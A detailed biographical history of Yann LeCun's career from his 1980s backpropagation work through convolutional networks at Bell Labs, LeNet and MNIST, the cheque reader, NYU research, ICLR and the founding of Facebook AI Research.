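# Yann LeCun's career: from Bell Labs to NYU, Meta and AMI Labs

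## Education and early work on backpropagation, 1980–1988

Yann LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, is a French-American computer scientist best known for developing convolutional networks, a type of neural network widely used to recognise images. According to Dartmouth's profile *Yann LeCun*, he is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company building AI systems that learn to predict the physical world, and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom he met in the 1980s. His early papers use the older spelling Le Cun.

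### Neural networks around 1980

A neural network is a program made of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the connection's weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into an output. In older designs, the output was 1 if the sum exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Hinton (1989) explained in *Connectionist Learning Procedures* that a network's long-term knowledge is stored in its connections and their weights, so learning consists of changing them. To train a network to recognise the letter A, a procedure runs examples through it and adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, without anyone writing rules for recognising the letter.

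The perceptron, a learning machine of the late 1950s, had one layer of trainable weights and a simple rule that would find correct weights whenever they existed, but for many tasks they do not exist. The classic example is "exclusive or", in which a unit with two inputs should switch on when exactly one of them is on. Suppose the inputs have weights w₁ and w₂, and the unit switches on when the total weight of the active inputs exceeds a threshold θ. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so θ cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. Their sum then also exceeds θ, so the unit incorrectly switches on when both inputs are on.

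*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) describes a network that solves the problem with one extra unit. This "hidden" unit, placed between input and output, switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2, which cancels the unwanted response. Such weights are difficult to find automatically because a training example specifies what the output should be but not what the hidden units should do. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed the limits of the perceptron and recognised that hidden units would remove them, but nobody had a rule for training hidden units that was as reliable as the perceptron's.

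Most Western researchers then stopped working on neural networks, or at least stopped using the name. According to LeCun, many continued with much the same mathematics under the names "adaptive filters" and "statistical pattern recognition", while work on neural networks as such continued mainly in Japan.

### A student without a field

LeCun became interested in learning machines by accident around 1980, while studying electrical engineering at ESIEE in Paris. He came across the transcript of a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget over whether language is innate. Seymour Papert, speaking on Piaget's side, praised the perceptron's ability to learn. LeCun said on Tom Mitchell's podcast *Machine Learning* that he was fascinated that anyone had worked on such machines. He spent his free Wednesday afternoons reading the old literature in a library and found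 that the field was dead, which he blames on *Perceptrons*, a book Papert co-wrote.

LeCun's *Biographical Sketch* lists an engineering diploma from ESIEE in 1983, a DEA (a French postgraduate research diploma) in 1984 and a PhD in 1987, the last two from Université Pierre et Marie Curie in Paris. Finding a supervisor was difficult because the few people in France who studied machine learning worked with symbols and logical rules. LeCun had a fellowship, an office and computers from his engineering school, so he needed a supervisor only to sign the papers. Maurice Milgram, who did not work on neural networks at the time, agreed to do so.

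By then LeCun had concluded from the papers of the 1960s that researchers lacked a way to train several layers of a network at once. Around 1982, before he had his first degree, he became convinced that some signal would have to travel from the network's output back towards its input. On his research page, LeCun dates his first version of the algorithm to his DEA work of 1983–84 and acknowledges that he had no theoretical justification for it then.

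### How backpropagation works

Backpropagation, the method that became standard, works backwards from the output to compute how much each weight contributed to the network's error, so that every weight can be corrected. It needs units whose output changes smoothly. A threshold unit is unsuitable because its output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect. The usual replacement in the 1980s was the logistic function, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the total input x increases.

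The smallest case is a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. In this example, the input is 1, the weight into the hidden unit is 0.5, the weight from the hidden unit to the output unit is 2, and the desired output is 0.

1. **Forward pass.** The hidden unit receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the logistic function turns this into 0.622. The output unit receives 0.622 × 2 = 1.245 and produces 0.776.
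2. **Error.** The usual measure is half the squared difference between actual and desired output: ½ × 0.776² = 0.301.
3. **Chain rule.** The error changes with the output at a rate of 0.776, the difference itself. The slope of the logistic function at that point is y(1 − y) = 0.776 × 0.224 = 0.174, so the error changes with the output unit's total input at a rate of 0.776 × 0.174 = 0.135. Multiplying by the signal that came through the second weight gives that weight's share: 0.135 × 0.622 = 0.084. To go one layer further back, multiply 0.135 by the weight itself, 2, which gives 0.270 as the effect of the hidden unit's output on the error. The hidden unit's slope is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, and 0.270 × 0.235 × 1 gives the first weight's share, 0.063.
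4. **Weight update.** Subtract from each weight its share times a step size, here 1. The weights become 0.437 and 1.916.

A second forward pass gives an output of 0.762 and an error of 0.290, slightly better than before. Training repeats this process over many examples, often thousands of times. When a hidden unit feeds several units above it, the procedure adds up the effects that come back along all those connections. One backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass, however many weights there are, which makes the method practical.

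### The 1985 paper

LeCun published his own version in French in June 1985, at the Cognitiva conference in Paris, under a title that translates as "A learning scheme for asymmetric threshold networks". He kept the threshold units. Threshold functions were common building blocks of learning networks, as Le Cun (1986) noted in *Learning Process in an Asymmetric Threshold Network*. They gave him no slopes to multiply, so his algorithm sent back a "virtual target value" for each hidden unit, meaning the state that the unit should have been in.

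In the same small network, the target method gives the hidden unit a desired state instead of the quantity (0.270) that the derivative method produces. With thresholds at zero, both units switch on, but the output unit should be off. Because the connection between them has a positive weight, the hidden unit helps keep the output unit on, so its target is "off". The weight coming into the hidden unit can then be adjusted toward that target, as it would be for an output unit.

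Plaut, Nowlan and Hinton (1986), in *Experiments on learning by back propagation*, tested a close relative of this scheme against the standard one. Their variant used graded units and added a factor for how far the units above agreed about a hidden unit's target. LeCun's algorithm had neither feature, so the results bear on it only indirectly. On a task of memorising ten random associations, the variant, which passes back targets, took an average of 219 sweeps through the examples, compared with 100 for the standard method, which passes back derivatives. On another task the variant sometimes failed because two hidden units learned to do the same thing. It did better in a chain of ten hidden layers with a single unit each. The standard method failed there because the derivative shrank at every layer on the way back (the slope of the logistic function is never more than a quarter). Targets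 do not shrink in this way, and the variant solved the task in 115 sweeps. In more ordinary networks, though, extra layers hurt the variant more than they hurt the standard method.

### Who invented backpropagation

No one person invented backpropagation. It applies the chain rule from the end of a computation to its beginning, and control theorists used this calculation well before anyone trained a neural network with it. LeCun made this point in his 1988 paper on the theory, according to notes by the blogger troylee2008 (2010). Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, set out the general procedure in a 1970 thesis on rounding errors, without reference to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed it in a 1974 Harvard thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences and later proposed it for neural networks. David Parker derived a version in 1985 under the name "learning-logic".

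David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams issued their report in September 1985, three months after Cognitiva, and already cited LeCun for "a roughly similar learning scheme". *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), their short version in *Nature*, made the method famous and credited Parker and LeCun with discovering variants independently. The paper's real advance was to show what the method could do. One network learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, from 100 of the 104 possible statements of the form "Colin has aunt…", and got the remaining four right. Its hidden units came to encode nationality, generation and branch of the family, none of which the input stated. The 1985 report had also found that getting stuck at a poor set of weights, a widely feared problem in training, seldom mattered in practice.

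LeCun's 1985 algorithm seems best described as a variant of backpropagation. He calls it an early version and says that a special form of it was equivalent to backpropagation. He can fairly claim to have found it on his own, as a student with no expert supervisor, and to have published it before the *Nature* paper. Others had reached the underlying method before him, and the algorithm that everyone adopted was the one that passes derivatives.

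His theoretical contribution came slightly later, in the 1988 paper, which derived backpropagation with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for minimising a quantity subject to constraints. The quantity here is the error, and the constraints are the equations that fix each layer's output given the layer below:

L = E − Σₖ λₖ · (yₖ − f(Wₖyₖ₋₁))

In this formula, yₖ is the output of layer k, Wₖ holds its weights, f is the logistic function and λₖ is the multiplier for that layer. Setting the derivatives of L with respect to the multipliers to zero recovers the forward pass. Doing the same for the layer outputs yields the backward pass, and the multipliers are the backpropagated derivatives, which were 0.776 and 0.270 in the example above. The derivative of L with respect to the weights then gives the correction to them. LeCun had first reached the method by intuition, and this derivation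 placed it within the mathematics of optimal control.

### Hinton, the thesis and Toronto

The 1985 work also ended LeCun's isolation. Early that year he met Terry Sejnowski, a collaborator of Hinton's, at a workshop in France and described his algorithm. Sejnowski kept quiet about his own work, but back in the United States he told Hinton, "There's this kid in France who's working on the same things we're doing." LeCun recounts this in Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019). Some months later Hinton came to a conference in France, read LeCun's paper in the proceedings and sought him out. The paper was in French, but Hinton could follow the mathematics. In 1986 he invited LeCun to a summer school at Carnegie Mellon University and gave him time to present his version of backpropagation.

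LeCun's thesis, *Modèles connexionnistes de l'apprentissage* ("Connectionist models of learning"), applied such networks to handwriting, to the diagnosis of abdominal pain and to finding splice sites in DNA. In the medical network, he assigned groups of hidden units to syndromes, and connected symptoms to syndromes and syndromes to diagnoses only where doctors knew of a causal link. This built knowledge of the problem into the network's structure, while training set the weights. He tried something similar for images, connecting each unit to only a small patch of the layer below, loosely as in the visual cortex. He still trained that system with virtual targets, and told Mitchell that it only sort of worked.

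LeCun joined Hinton's group at the University of Toronto in mid-1987 and spent much of his time finishing SN, a neural network simulator he had begun in Paris with Léon Bottou, then a student. Hinton thought LeCun was getting nothing done, but SN let him add a further constraint called shared weights. Units that received input from different parts of an image had to use the same set of weights, so a stroke detector learned in one place worked everywhere in the image. Rumelhart and colleagues had already kept weights equal in networks that repeat the same step, by averaging the corrections for those weights. LeCun applied the constraint across positions in an image, which is the central idea of the convolutional network.

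For his first test, LeCun drew only 120 digits with a mouse, shifted each into four positions to make 480 images, and trained five networks on 320 of them.

| Network | Connections | Independent weights | Correct on the other 160 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Two hidden layers, local connections | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
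| Local connections, first hidden layer shares weights | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
| Local connections, both hidden layers share weights | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

All five networks classified every training image correctly, so their results differed only on new images. The best network had the most connections and the fewest independent weights. However, the test suited networks with shared weights, which handle shifted images well. LeCun had shifted the images before splitting them at random, so most test images were shifted copies of drawings the networks had already seen. LeCun (1989) later concluded from this work that a network's architecture strongly influences how well it generalises.

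During the same period Renato De Mori, a professor at McGill University, invited LeCun to give a talk in Montreal. Yoshua Bengio, then a master's student, was in the audience and asked questions that showed he had thought hard about neural networks. LeCun decided to follow his progress. In October 1988 LeCun left Toronto for Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where he hired Bengio after Bengio had finished a PhD at McGill and a postdoc at MIT.

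## Bell Labs and the convolutional network, 1988–2003

LeCun joined the Adaptive Systems Research Department of AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. The group, led by Lawrence Jackel, was already training neural networks to read handwriting. The US Postal Service had supplied thousands of zip code digits from real envelopes, and the group had a working reader. Denker, Gardner and colleagues presented it in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (1988) as a combination of classical techniques and neural-network methods. They had chosen the weights of the first few layers by hand to pick out useful features, so only the later layers learned from examples.

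Most recognition systems of the time divided the work this way. The hand-made part took most of the design effort, largely determined the accuracy and had to be redone for each new problem, as LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) explained in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. LeCun's Toronto experiments with shared weights suggested that training could set the early weights as well.

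The historian Harry Law, in *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, describes how the laboratory's researchers and spokespeople used the language of neurophysiology to present neural networks as reproducing feats of perception. LeCun later called the biological inspiration "very tenuous", in a remark quoted in Michael Nielsen's textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, which is why he says "convolutional nets" and "units" instead of "neural nets" and "neurons".

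### How a convolutional network works

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel. Nothing in this structure reflects which pixels are neighbours, so training would go just as well if someone scrambled the pixels of all the images in the same way. A convolutional network has two facts about images built in: neighbouring pixels form meaningful shapes, and a shape that matters in one part of an image probably matters elsewhere too.

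Each unit in the first layer receives signals from only a small window of the image, such as 5×5 pixels, so it can respond only to a local feature such as an edge, a corner or the end of a stroke. Units at different positions share weights, as in LeCun's Toronto networks, so they all detect the same feature. Their outputs, arranged like their windows, form a feature map.

A three-pixel window with weights −1, 0 and 1 produces 0 1 1 0 as it slides along the pixel row 0 0 0 1 1 1, where 0 is white and 1 is black. The 1s in the result mark the change from white to black. If the pixels shift one place to the right, to 0 0 0 0 1 1, the result also shifts, to 0 0 1 1. This sliding weighted sum is a convolution, which gives the network its name.

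Each map detects one feature, so each layer has several maps with different weights. Units in later layers take input from windows in several maps and can combine edges and corners into larger shapes.

Resolution falls from layer to layer. A 7 has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke at the bottom, but their exact positions vary from writer to writer. The network discards this positional detail by moving its windows two pixels at a time or by averaging each 2×2 block of a map. The last layer combines what remains into ten outputs, one for each digit, and the strongest output gives the answer.

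To train such a network, backpropagation needs only one extra step, which adds up the corrections for all the connections that share a weight.

### The first layer in numbers

LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) published their first zip-code network in the journal *Neural Computation*, under the title *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*. Its input is an image of 16×16 pixels, and its first layer has 12 feature maps of 8×8 units, with 5×5 windows spaced two pixels apart. The unit in row i and column j of map m computes

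yₘ(i, j) = f( bₘ(i, j) + Σ wₘ(p, q) · x(2i + p, 2j + q) )

Here x is the image, f is a smooth function such as the logistic function, and the sum runs over the 25 positions (p, q) in the window. The bias b is an adjustable constant that acts as a threshold. The weights w depend on the map and the position within the window, but not on i and j, so all units in a map share them. Eight windows two pixels apart span 19 pixels, so those at the edge extend past the image onto blank background.

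The layer had 12 maps of 8 × 8 units, or 768 units in total. Each unit had 25 connections to pixels and one to its bias, which made 768 × 26 = 19,968 connections. If every unit had received the whole image, there would have been 197,376. Units in the same map shared their weights, so the layer had only 12 × 25 = 300 weights, but each unit kept its own bias, which added 768 parameters. The total was 1,068 free parameters, which matches the figure in the notes to a later reimplementation listed on Ecosyste.ms. If each map had shared a single bias, the total would have been 312.

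### Two papers, two networks

Le Cun, Boser and colleagues presented a second network the same year in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, a paper at the NIPS conference on neural information processing. Both papers used 9,298 handwritten digits from mail that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, but the NIPS paper also used printed digits.

| | *Neural Computation* | NIPS |
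|---|---|---|
| Training digits | 7,291 handwritten | 7,291 handwritten, 2,549 printed |
| Test digits | 2,007 handwritten | 2,007 handwritten, 700 printed |
| First layer | 12 maps of 8×8 | 4 maps of 24×24 |
| Connections | about 64,000 | 98,442 |
| Free parameters | 9,760 | 2,578 |
| Errors on all test digits | 5.0% | 3.4% |

(The NIPS paper gives the number of printed digits as 3,349, but its training and test sets add up to 3,249.)

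The two error rates are not directly comparable. The NIPS network's 3.4% error rate on 2,707 digits amounts to about 92 mistakes, all on handwritten digits, so its error rate on those was about 4.6%. It did slightly better on handwriting, but the main improvement was in size, as it had about a quarter of the parameters. It had separate averaging layers and shared its biases, and three-quarters of its remaining parameters were in the final layer, where 192 units connected to ten outputs without sharing weights.

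LeCun, John Denker, Sara Solla and others had shrunk the earlier design with a method called Optimal Brain Damage. It uses second derivatives to estimate how much the error would rise if a given weight were set to zero, deletes the weights whose removal would raise it least, and retrains the rest. This works better than deleting the smallest weights, because a small weight can still be important.

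For a post office, misreading a digit is worse than passing it to a human sorter, so Le Cun and colleagues also measured how many digits the network had to reject for errors to fall to 1%. It had to reject 9% of the handwritten digits. They set the rejection thresholds using the test digits, which makes this figure somewhat optimistic. About half of the errors, however, came from digits that software had cut out badly at an earlier step, and another quarter came from wrong labels. Training took three days on a workstation. The trained network could then run on a signal-processing chip in an ordinary PC and read 10 to 12 digits a second from a camera.

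In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the *Neural Computation* network for a blog post, *Deep Neural Nets*. The original paper reports 102 mistakes on the test digits, and Karpathy's version made 82, or 4.1%. This only roughly confirms the original result, because the original data seem to be lost and Karpathy used shrunken digits from a later collection. His version trained in 90 seconds on a laptop. With modern training methods, such as adding shifted copies of the images, he cut the mistakes to 32 without enlarging the network, so the 1989 design could have produced much better results than anyone then knew how to get from it.

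### Credit for the convolutional network

The department's 1988 reader had already used a neural network to identify handwritten characters, although Guinness World Records lists LeCun's 1989 system as the *First neural network to identify handwritten characters*. Others had also invented the main parts of the convolutional design before LeCun.

The Japanese researcher Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron around 1980. It alternated layers of local feature detectors with layers that reduced resolution, following David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of simple and complex cells in the visual system of cats. Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged its resemblance to their own network in their NIPS paper. The two networks differed mainly in training. The neocognitron formed its features without labelled examples, and Fukushima had no method like backpropagation to adjust all the layers towards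 correct answers.

In the late 1980s, Alex Waibel and colleagues, including Hinton, used backpropagation to train time-delay networks for speech. These networks applied the same weights at successive moments of a recording to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. They were convolutional networks in one dimension, time, while LeCun's used two spatial dimensions. In 1988, Wei Zhang and colleagues in Japan also used backpropagation to train a shift-invariant network for images.

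LeCun therefore did not invent the convolutional network alone. His group combined the parts in two dimensions, trained every layer from the pixels up and showed that the network worked on messy real data. Both 1989 papers have the same seven authors: LeCun, Bernhard Boser, Denker, Donnie Henderson, Richard Howard, Wayne Hubbard and Jackel. The Bell Labs patent on the design, filed in November 1989, lists Denker, Howard, Jackel and LeCun as inventors.

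### LeNet-5 and MNIST

The group later called its networks LeNet. LeNet-1, with about 2,600 parameters, matches the NIPS network, although some programmers use the name for the *Neural Computation* one. Larger networks needed more data than the Buffalo digits provided. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued two collections of digits, one written by Census Bureau employees and intended for training, the other written by high-school students and intended for testing. The employees wrote much more neatly, so results would have depended heavily on which collection was used for training.

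LeCun's team built MNIST, short for "modified NIST", by mixing handwritten digits from students and employees. It put digits from 250 students in the training set and digits from another 250 in the test set, then filled out both sets with employees' digits. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the standard test uses 10,000 more, half written by students and half by employees.

LeNet-5, the main network of the 1998 paper, takes a 32×32 image. Its first layer has six maps of 28×28 units. The units in each map share 25 weights and one bias, so the layer has 122,304 connections but only 156 parameters. The network averages over small areas of these maps, computes 16 maps of 10×10 units, and averages again. Layers of 120 and 84 units then lead to the ten outputs. The whole network has more than 340,000 connections and 60,000 parameters.

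LeCun and colleagues compared it with many other methods on the same digits. Here are some of their results:

| Method | Test errors |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12% |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the label of the most similar training images) | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers | 2.95% |
| LeNet-1 | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1–1.4% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, distorted images added in training | 0.8% |
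| Support vector machine, adapted to distortions | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | 0.7% |

The uncertainty in these rates is about 0.1 percentage points, so the top three are nearly tied. Straightening slanted digits first cut the error rate of a fully connected network with one hidden layer from 4.7% to 1.6%. Part of the convolutional network's advantage was that it did not need such preparation.

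In 1989 the group had tried to keep the number of parameters as low as possible, but with eight times as many training digits, the larger LeNets did better than LeNet-1. A structure suited to images worked best with as much capacity as the data could support.

### Reading cheques

A cheque reader has to find the amount and separate its digits before it can recognise them, and a mistake at any stage can spoil the result. LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner designed a graph transformer network that keeps many possible interpretations until the end. Each stage passes on a graph, a set of points joined by arcs. Each arc carries a possible reading of one part of the cheque and a penalty that is higher for less plausible readings. A path through the graph is a complete reading, and its penalty is the sum of the penalties on its arcs.

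1. The field locator finds areas that may contain the amount. On business cheques this is difficult because dates and cheque numbers look similar.
2. The segmenter proposes more cuts than necessary and lists the ways of grouping the resulting pieces of ink into characters.
3. LeNet-5 assigns each candidate character a penalty for each of 95 printable symbols, and one for "rubbish", such as half a digit.
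4. A grammar of valid amounts removes all impossible sequences.
5. A search finds the remaining path with the lowest total penalty.

Suppose an amount consists of three pieces of ink, and the last two are halves of a badly written 4. Read separately, the pieces might look like "1", "L" and "1", with penalties of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.6. With the last two joined, they might look like "1" and "4", with penalties of 0.3 and 0.4, a total of 0.7. The "1L1" reading has the lower penalty, but the grammar excludes it because an amount cannot contain an L, so the system reads 14.

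Because the penalties vary smoothly with the system's parameters, backpropagation can train several stages together. This joint training lowers the penalty of the correct amount relative to all the alternatives, and people need to label only the amount on each cheque, not each character. It made only a minor difference in the cheque reader because the team applied it to a small subset of the parameters. LeCun and colleagues attributed the improvement over their previous system mainly to a larger recogniser trained on more data, better use of the grammar and easier tuning.

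The cheque reader also estimated its confidence by comparing the best reading with all the others, and passed doubtful cheques to people. Banks considered automation worthwhile if a machine could read half of the cheques with less than 1% errors. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. The previous system had read 68% correctly with the same error rate. This test is weak evidence of how well the new system read handwriting.

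NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its cheque-reading machines, and several US banks began using it in June 1996. The number of cheques it read is less certain. *Global Training of Document Processing Systems Using Graph Transformer Networks* (Bottou et al., 1997) gives a figure of millions a month. The 1998 paper gives "millions of checks per month" in one place and millions a day in others.

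LeCun writes in his biography that the technology read between 10 and 20% of all US cheques in the early 2000s. According to MIT News, Americans wrote more than 50 billion cheques a year, or about 137 million a day. LeCun's estimate would therefore mean roughly 14 to 27 million a day, several times the "several million" figure for 1998. Use may well have grown that much after 1998, but the estimate rests on LeCun's own account. Even the lower figures make the cheque reader a major commercial use of neural networks at a time when the field was losing interest in them.

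### AT&T's break-up and the years away

In 1996 AT&T split into three companies. Most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, an equipment maker. NCR became independent, which separated it from the researchers behind its cheque reader. LeCun stayed with AT&T as head of the Image Processing Research Department at its new laboratory, AT&T Labs-Research.

LeCun did not work on neural networks from 1996 to 2002, according to Intel's *The Oral History of AI*, an article based on a podcast interview with him. The 1998 paper appeared during this period but described a system that was already in use. His main project was now DjVu, a file format for scanned documents that he developed with Bottou and others. DjVu stores text separately from the background because letters need a higher resolution than the colour and texture of the paper. It compresses each layer with a suitable method, which made scanned pages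 small enough for the slow internet connections of the time. LeCun reports that hundreds of websites and publishers adopted it.

Meanwhile many researchers had turned to support vector machines, a method with roots in the same laboratory. Boser, LeCun's co-author on the 1989 papers, had helped develop it with Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. The problem of finding this boundary has a single best solution, and Vapnik's theory gave reasons to expect a wide gap to work well on new examples.

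Neural networks came with no such assurance. LeCun and colleagues conceded in 1998 that it was "somewhat of a theoretical mystery" why training did not get stuck at poor weights. Networks also needed careful design, plenty of data and a lot of computing time (LeNet-5 took two to three days to train). A support vector machine came close to their accuracy with no built-in knowledge of images, a result LeCun and colleagues called "most remarkable". Where data and computing power were scarce, classifiers with hand-designed features often worked well. Edward Dixon, who wrote the Intel article and once designed such features himself, adds that solving a problem directly is more satisfying than collecting data for a machine to learn from.

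LeCun recalls that others ignored and even mocked neural networks in these years. He kept what he calls "a sort of heuristic belief" in them, and points out that convolutional networks always had the best results on MNIST, though their lead was too small to settle which method was better. The difference in computation was larger. A standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, while LeNet-5 needed about 400,000. A more efficient version of the support vector machine reduced this to 650,000, with an error rate of 1.1%. Given the evidence available in the 1990s, it was reasonable to prefer support vector machines but not to mock neural networks. In 1998, LeCun and colleagues predicted that the advantage of neural networks would grow as training collections did, and the 2012 ImageNet result confirmed their prediction.

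In 2002 LeCun left AT&T to become a Fellow of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton and resumed his work on neural networks. He became a professor at New York University in 2003.

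## NYU, Facebook AI Research and the Turing Award, 2003–2025

At New York University, LeCun tried to extend convolutional networks from characters to everyday objects and outdoor scenes. He, Fu Jie Huang and Bottou photographed 50 toys (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars) from many angles and in different lighting. They trained classifiers on half of the toys and tested them on the rest. In their 2004 results, a convolutional network misclassified about 7% of the toys on plain backgrounds, and a support vector machine misclassified about 13%. Their error rates had been much closer on handwritten digits.

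LeCun also worked on robots that steer by sight. In one project, a person drove a small off-road truck by remote control while its two cameras recorded images. A convolutional network learned to predict the person's steering from the pixels, and the truck could then avoid obstacles by itself at about two metres a second.

A later robot, built for a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, needed no human teacher. It compared the views from two cameras to tell open ground from obstacles, but this worked only up to about 12 metres away. It then used the nearby terrain as labelled examples to learn what each kind looked like, which let it identify paths and obstacles more than 100 metres ahead. This was an early case of self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data by predicting one part of it from another.

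LeCun's theoretical work at NYU centred on energy-based models. Such a model assigns a number E(x, y), called the energy, to each pair of an input x and a possible answer y. The energy is low if the two fit together and high if they do not, and the model's answer is the y with the lowest energy. The cheque reader already worked this way, with the image as x, a reading of the amount as y and the total penalty as the energy. Training must lower the energy of correct answers and keep the energy of wrong ones high, because a model that gave every pair the same low energy would be useless.

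Few other researchers were interested in neural networks at the time. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funded a programme, initially directed by Hinton, that brought together LeCun, Bengio and others. LeCun told Facebook AI that the revolution in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, started with this programme. He recalls that the group's ideas began to gain ground around 2007.

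NYU put LeCun in charge of its data science initiative in 2012, and he became the founding director of its Center for Data Science in 2013. According to his biography, he also led NYU's part in a $36 million project with UC Berkeley and the University of Washington to develop data-driven methods for the sciences.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Its annual contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of them to train on, in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its answer counted as wrong only if none was correct. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, entered a group of convolutional networks that had an error rate of 15.3%. The best rival entry, which used hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. A single Toronto network had an error rate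 of about 18%, so the lead did not depend on combining several.

The Toronto network had the same basic plan as LeNet-5, with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, but it was far larger.

| | LeNet-5 (1998) | Toronto network (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 60,000 | 1.2 million |
| Categories | 10 | 1,000 |
| Parameters | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training time | 2–3 days | 5–6 days on two graphics processors |

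Graphics processors, chips designed for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which let the Toronto group train a network a thousand times larger in about twice the time. The group also replaced the smooth function in each unit with max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, so corrections passed back through the network do not shrink as they do with the logistic function. LeCun's group had reported in 2009 that a similar step, called rectification, greatly improved object recognition. To keep the network from memorising its training images, the Toronto group switched off a random half of the units in two of the last layers at each training step.

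The result vindicated LeCun's view that a network should learn all its features from the pixels, though the Toronto group deserves the credit for demonstrating it at this scale. LeCun calls the result the key event of the deep learning revolution and says the computer vision community, which had been sceptical of convolutional networks, "was sold".

### ICLR and open reviewing

LeCun thought conferences had slowed the progress of ideas like these. Computer scientists publish much of their important work at conferences that reject most submissions. In *A New Publishing Model in Computer Science*, a pamphlet from about 2009, LeCun argues that reviewers favour small improvements to established methods over new ideas. One of his examples is SIFT, David Lowe's method for finding distinctive points in images. Conferences rejected early versions in the late 1990s, but LeCun reports that the 2004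 journal article became the most cited paper in engineering the following year.

He proposed letting anyone post a paper immediately and have it evaluated afterward. Independent groups of reviewers would compete to identify the best papers. Their reviews would be public, and reviewers would build a reputation for good judgement.

LeCun and Bengio put part of this plan into practice at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which first met in Scottsdale, Arizona, in May 2013. They founded it because researchers who studied how machines learn their own features had no common venue, as Bengio and Lecun explained in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013*. ICLR's *Publication Model* set out the procedure:

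1. Authors posted their papers on arXiv, a public repository, before anyone reviewed them.
2. The organisers appointed anonymous reviewers and published their reviews.
3. Anyone else could comment under their real name.
4. Authors could reply and revise their papers as often as they liked.
5. On a set date, the organisers decided which papers to present at the conference.

The first round drew 67 papers and 178 reviews, according to *Open Scholarship and Peer Review* (2013) by Soergel, Saunders and McCallum, who built the reviewing website. Nine papers received comments from people with no connection to the conference, one of whom found an important mistake in a proof.

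Public comment remained the weakest part of the system. In *The ICLR Experiment* (KDnuggets, 2016), Zachary Lipton, who had one paper accepted and one rejected that year, wrote that most papers received no public comments and that some authors had asked him to comment on theirs. He found the published reviews much more valuable, because young researchers could read nearly 900 of them and learn what reviewers found convincing. Previously, they had seen little beyond the reviews of their own papers.

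ICLR now hides authors' names from reviewers, and it has become one of the largest conferences in AI. The 2026 meeting had 9,954 participants, according to ICLR's 2026 fact sheet. It received 19,525 submissions and accepted about 27% of them, based on 76,139 reviews. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes the strain on reviewing. Some reviewers appeared to have used an LLM to write their reviews, and many papers cited works that did not exist. Someone also exploited a flaw in the reviewing website to release the names of authors and reviewers, which led to threats and attempts at collusion.

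ICLR kept the public reviews and early posting that LeCun wanted, but it also became a highly selective conference of the kind he had criticised. He had considered a flood of bad papers unlikely because merely posting a paper would do nothing for a researcher's career. But acceptance by ICLR does help a career, so researchers have a strong reason to submit whatever might get in. Bengio later complained in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* that his group faced a conference deadline roughly every two months.

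### Facebook AI Research

Facebook first approached LeCun and Bengio for advice on deep learning. When the company asked LeCun whether he would join, he said he was happy at NYU and did not want to leave New York, and he suggested other people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, then told him that he wanted to create a research laboratory with very ambitious goals. LeCun told Ball in an interview for NYU that Facebook had agreed to let him remain a part-time professor and run the laboratory from New York.

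He also wanted the laboratory to share its work. According to Goldman (2024), in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*, his first question to Zuckerberg was whether Facebook would make its research open source. Zuckerberg assured him that the company already did this with its platform software.

LeCun announced Facebook AI Research (FAIR) on 9 December 2013 in a post reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013). FAIR started with teams in New York, London and Menlo Park, California. LeCun stepped down as director of the Center for Data Science but kept his students and teaching at NYU.

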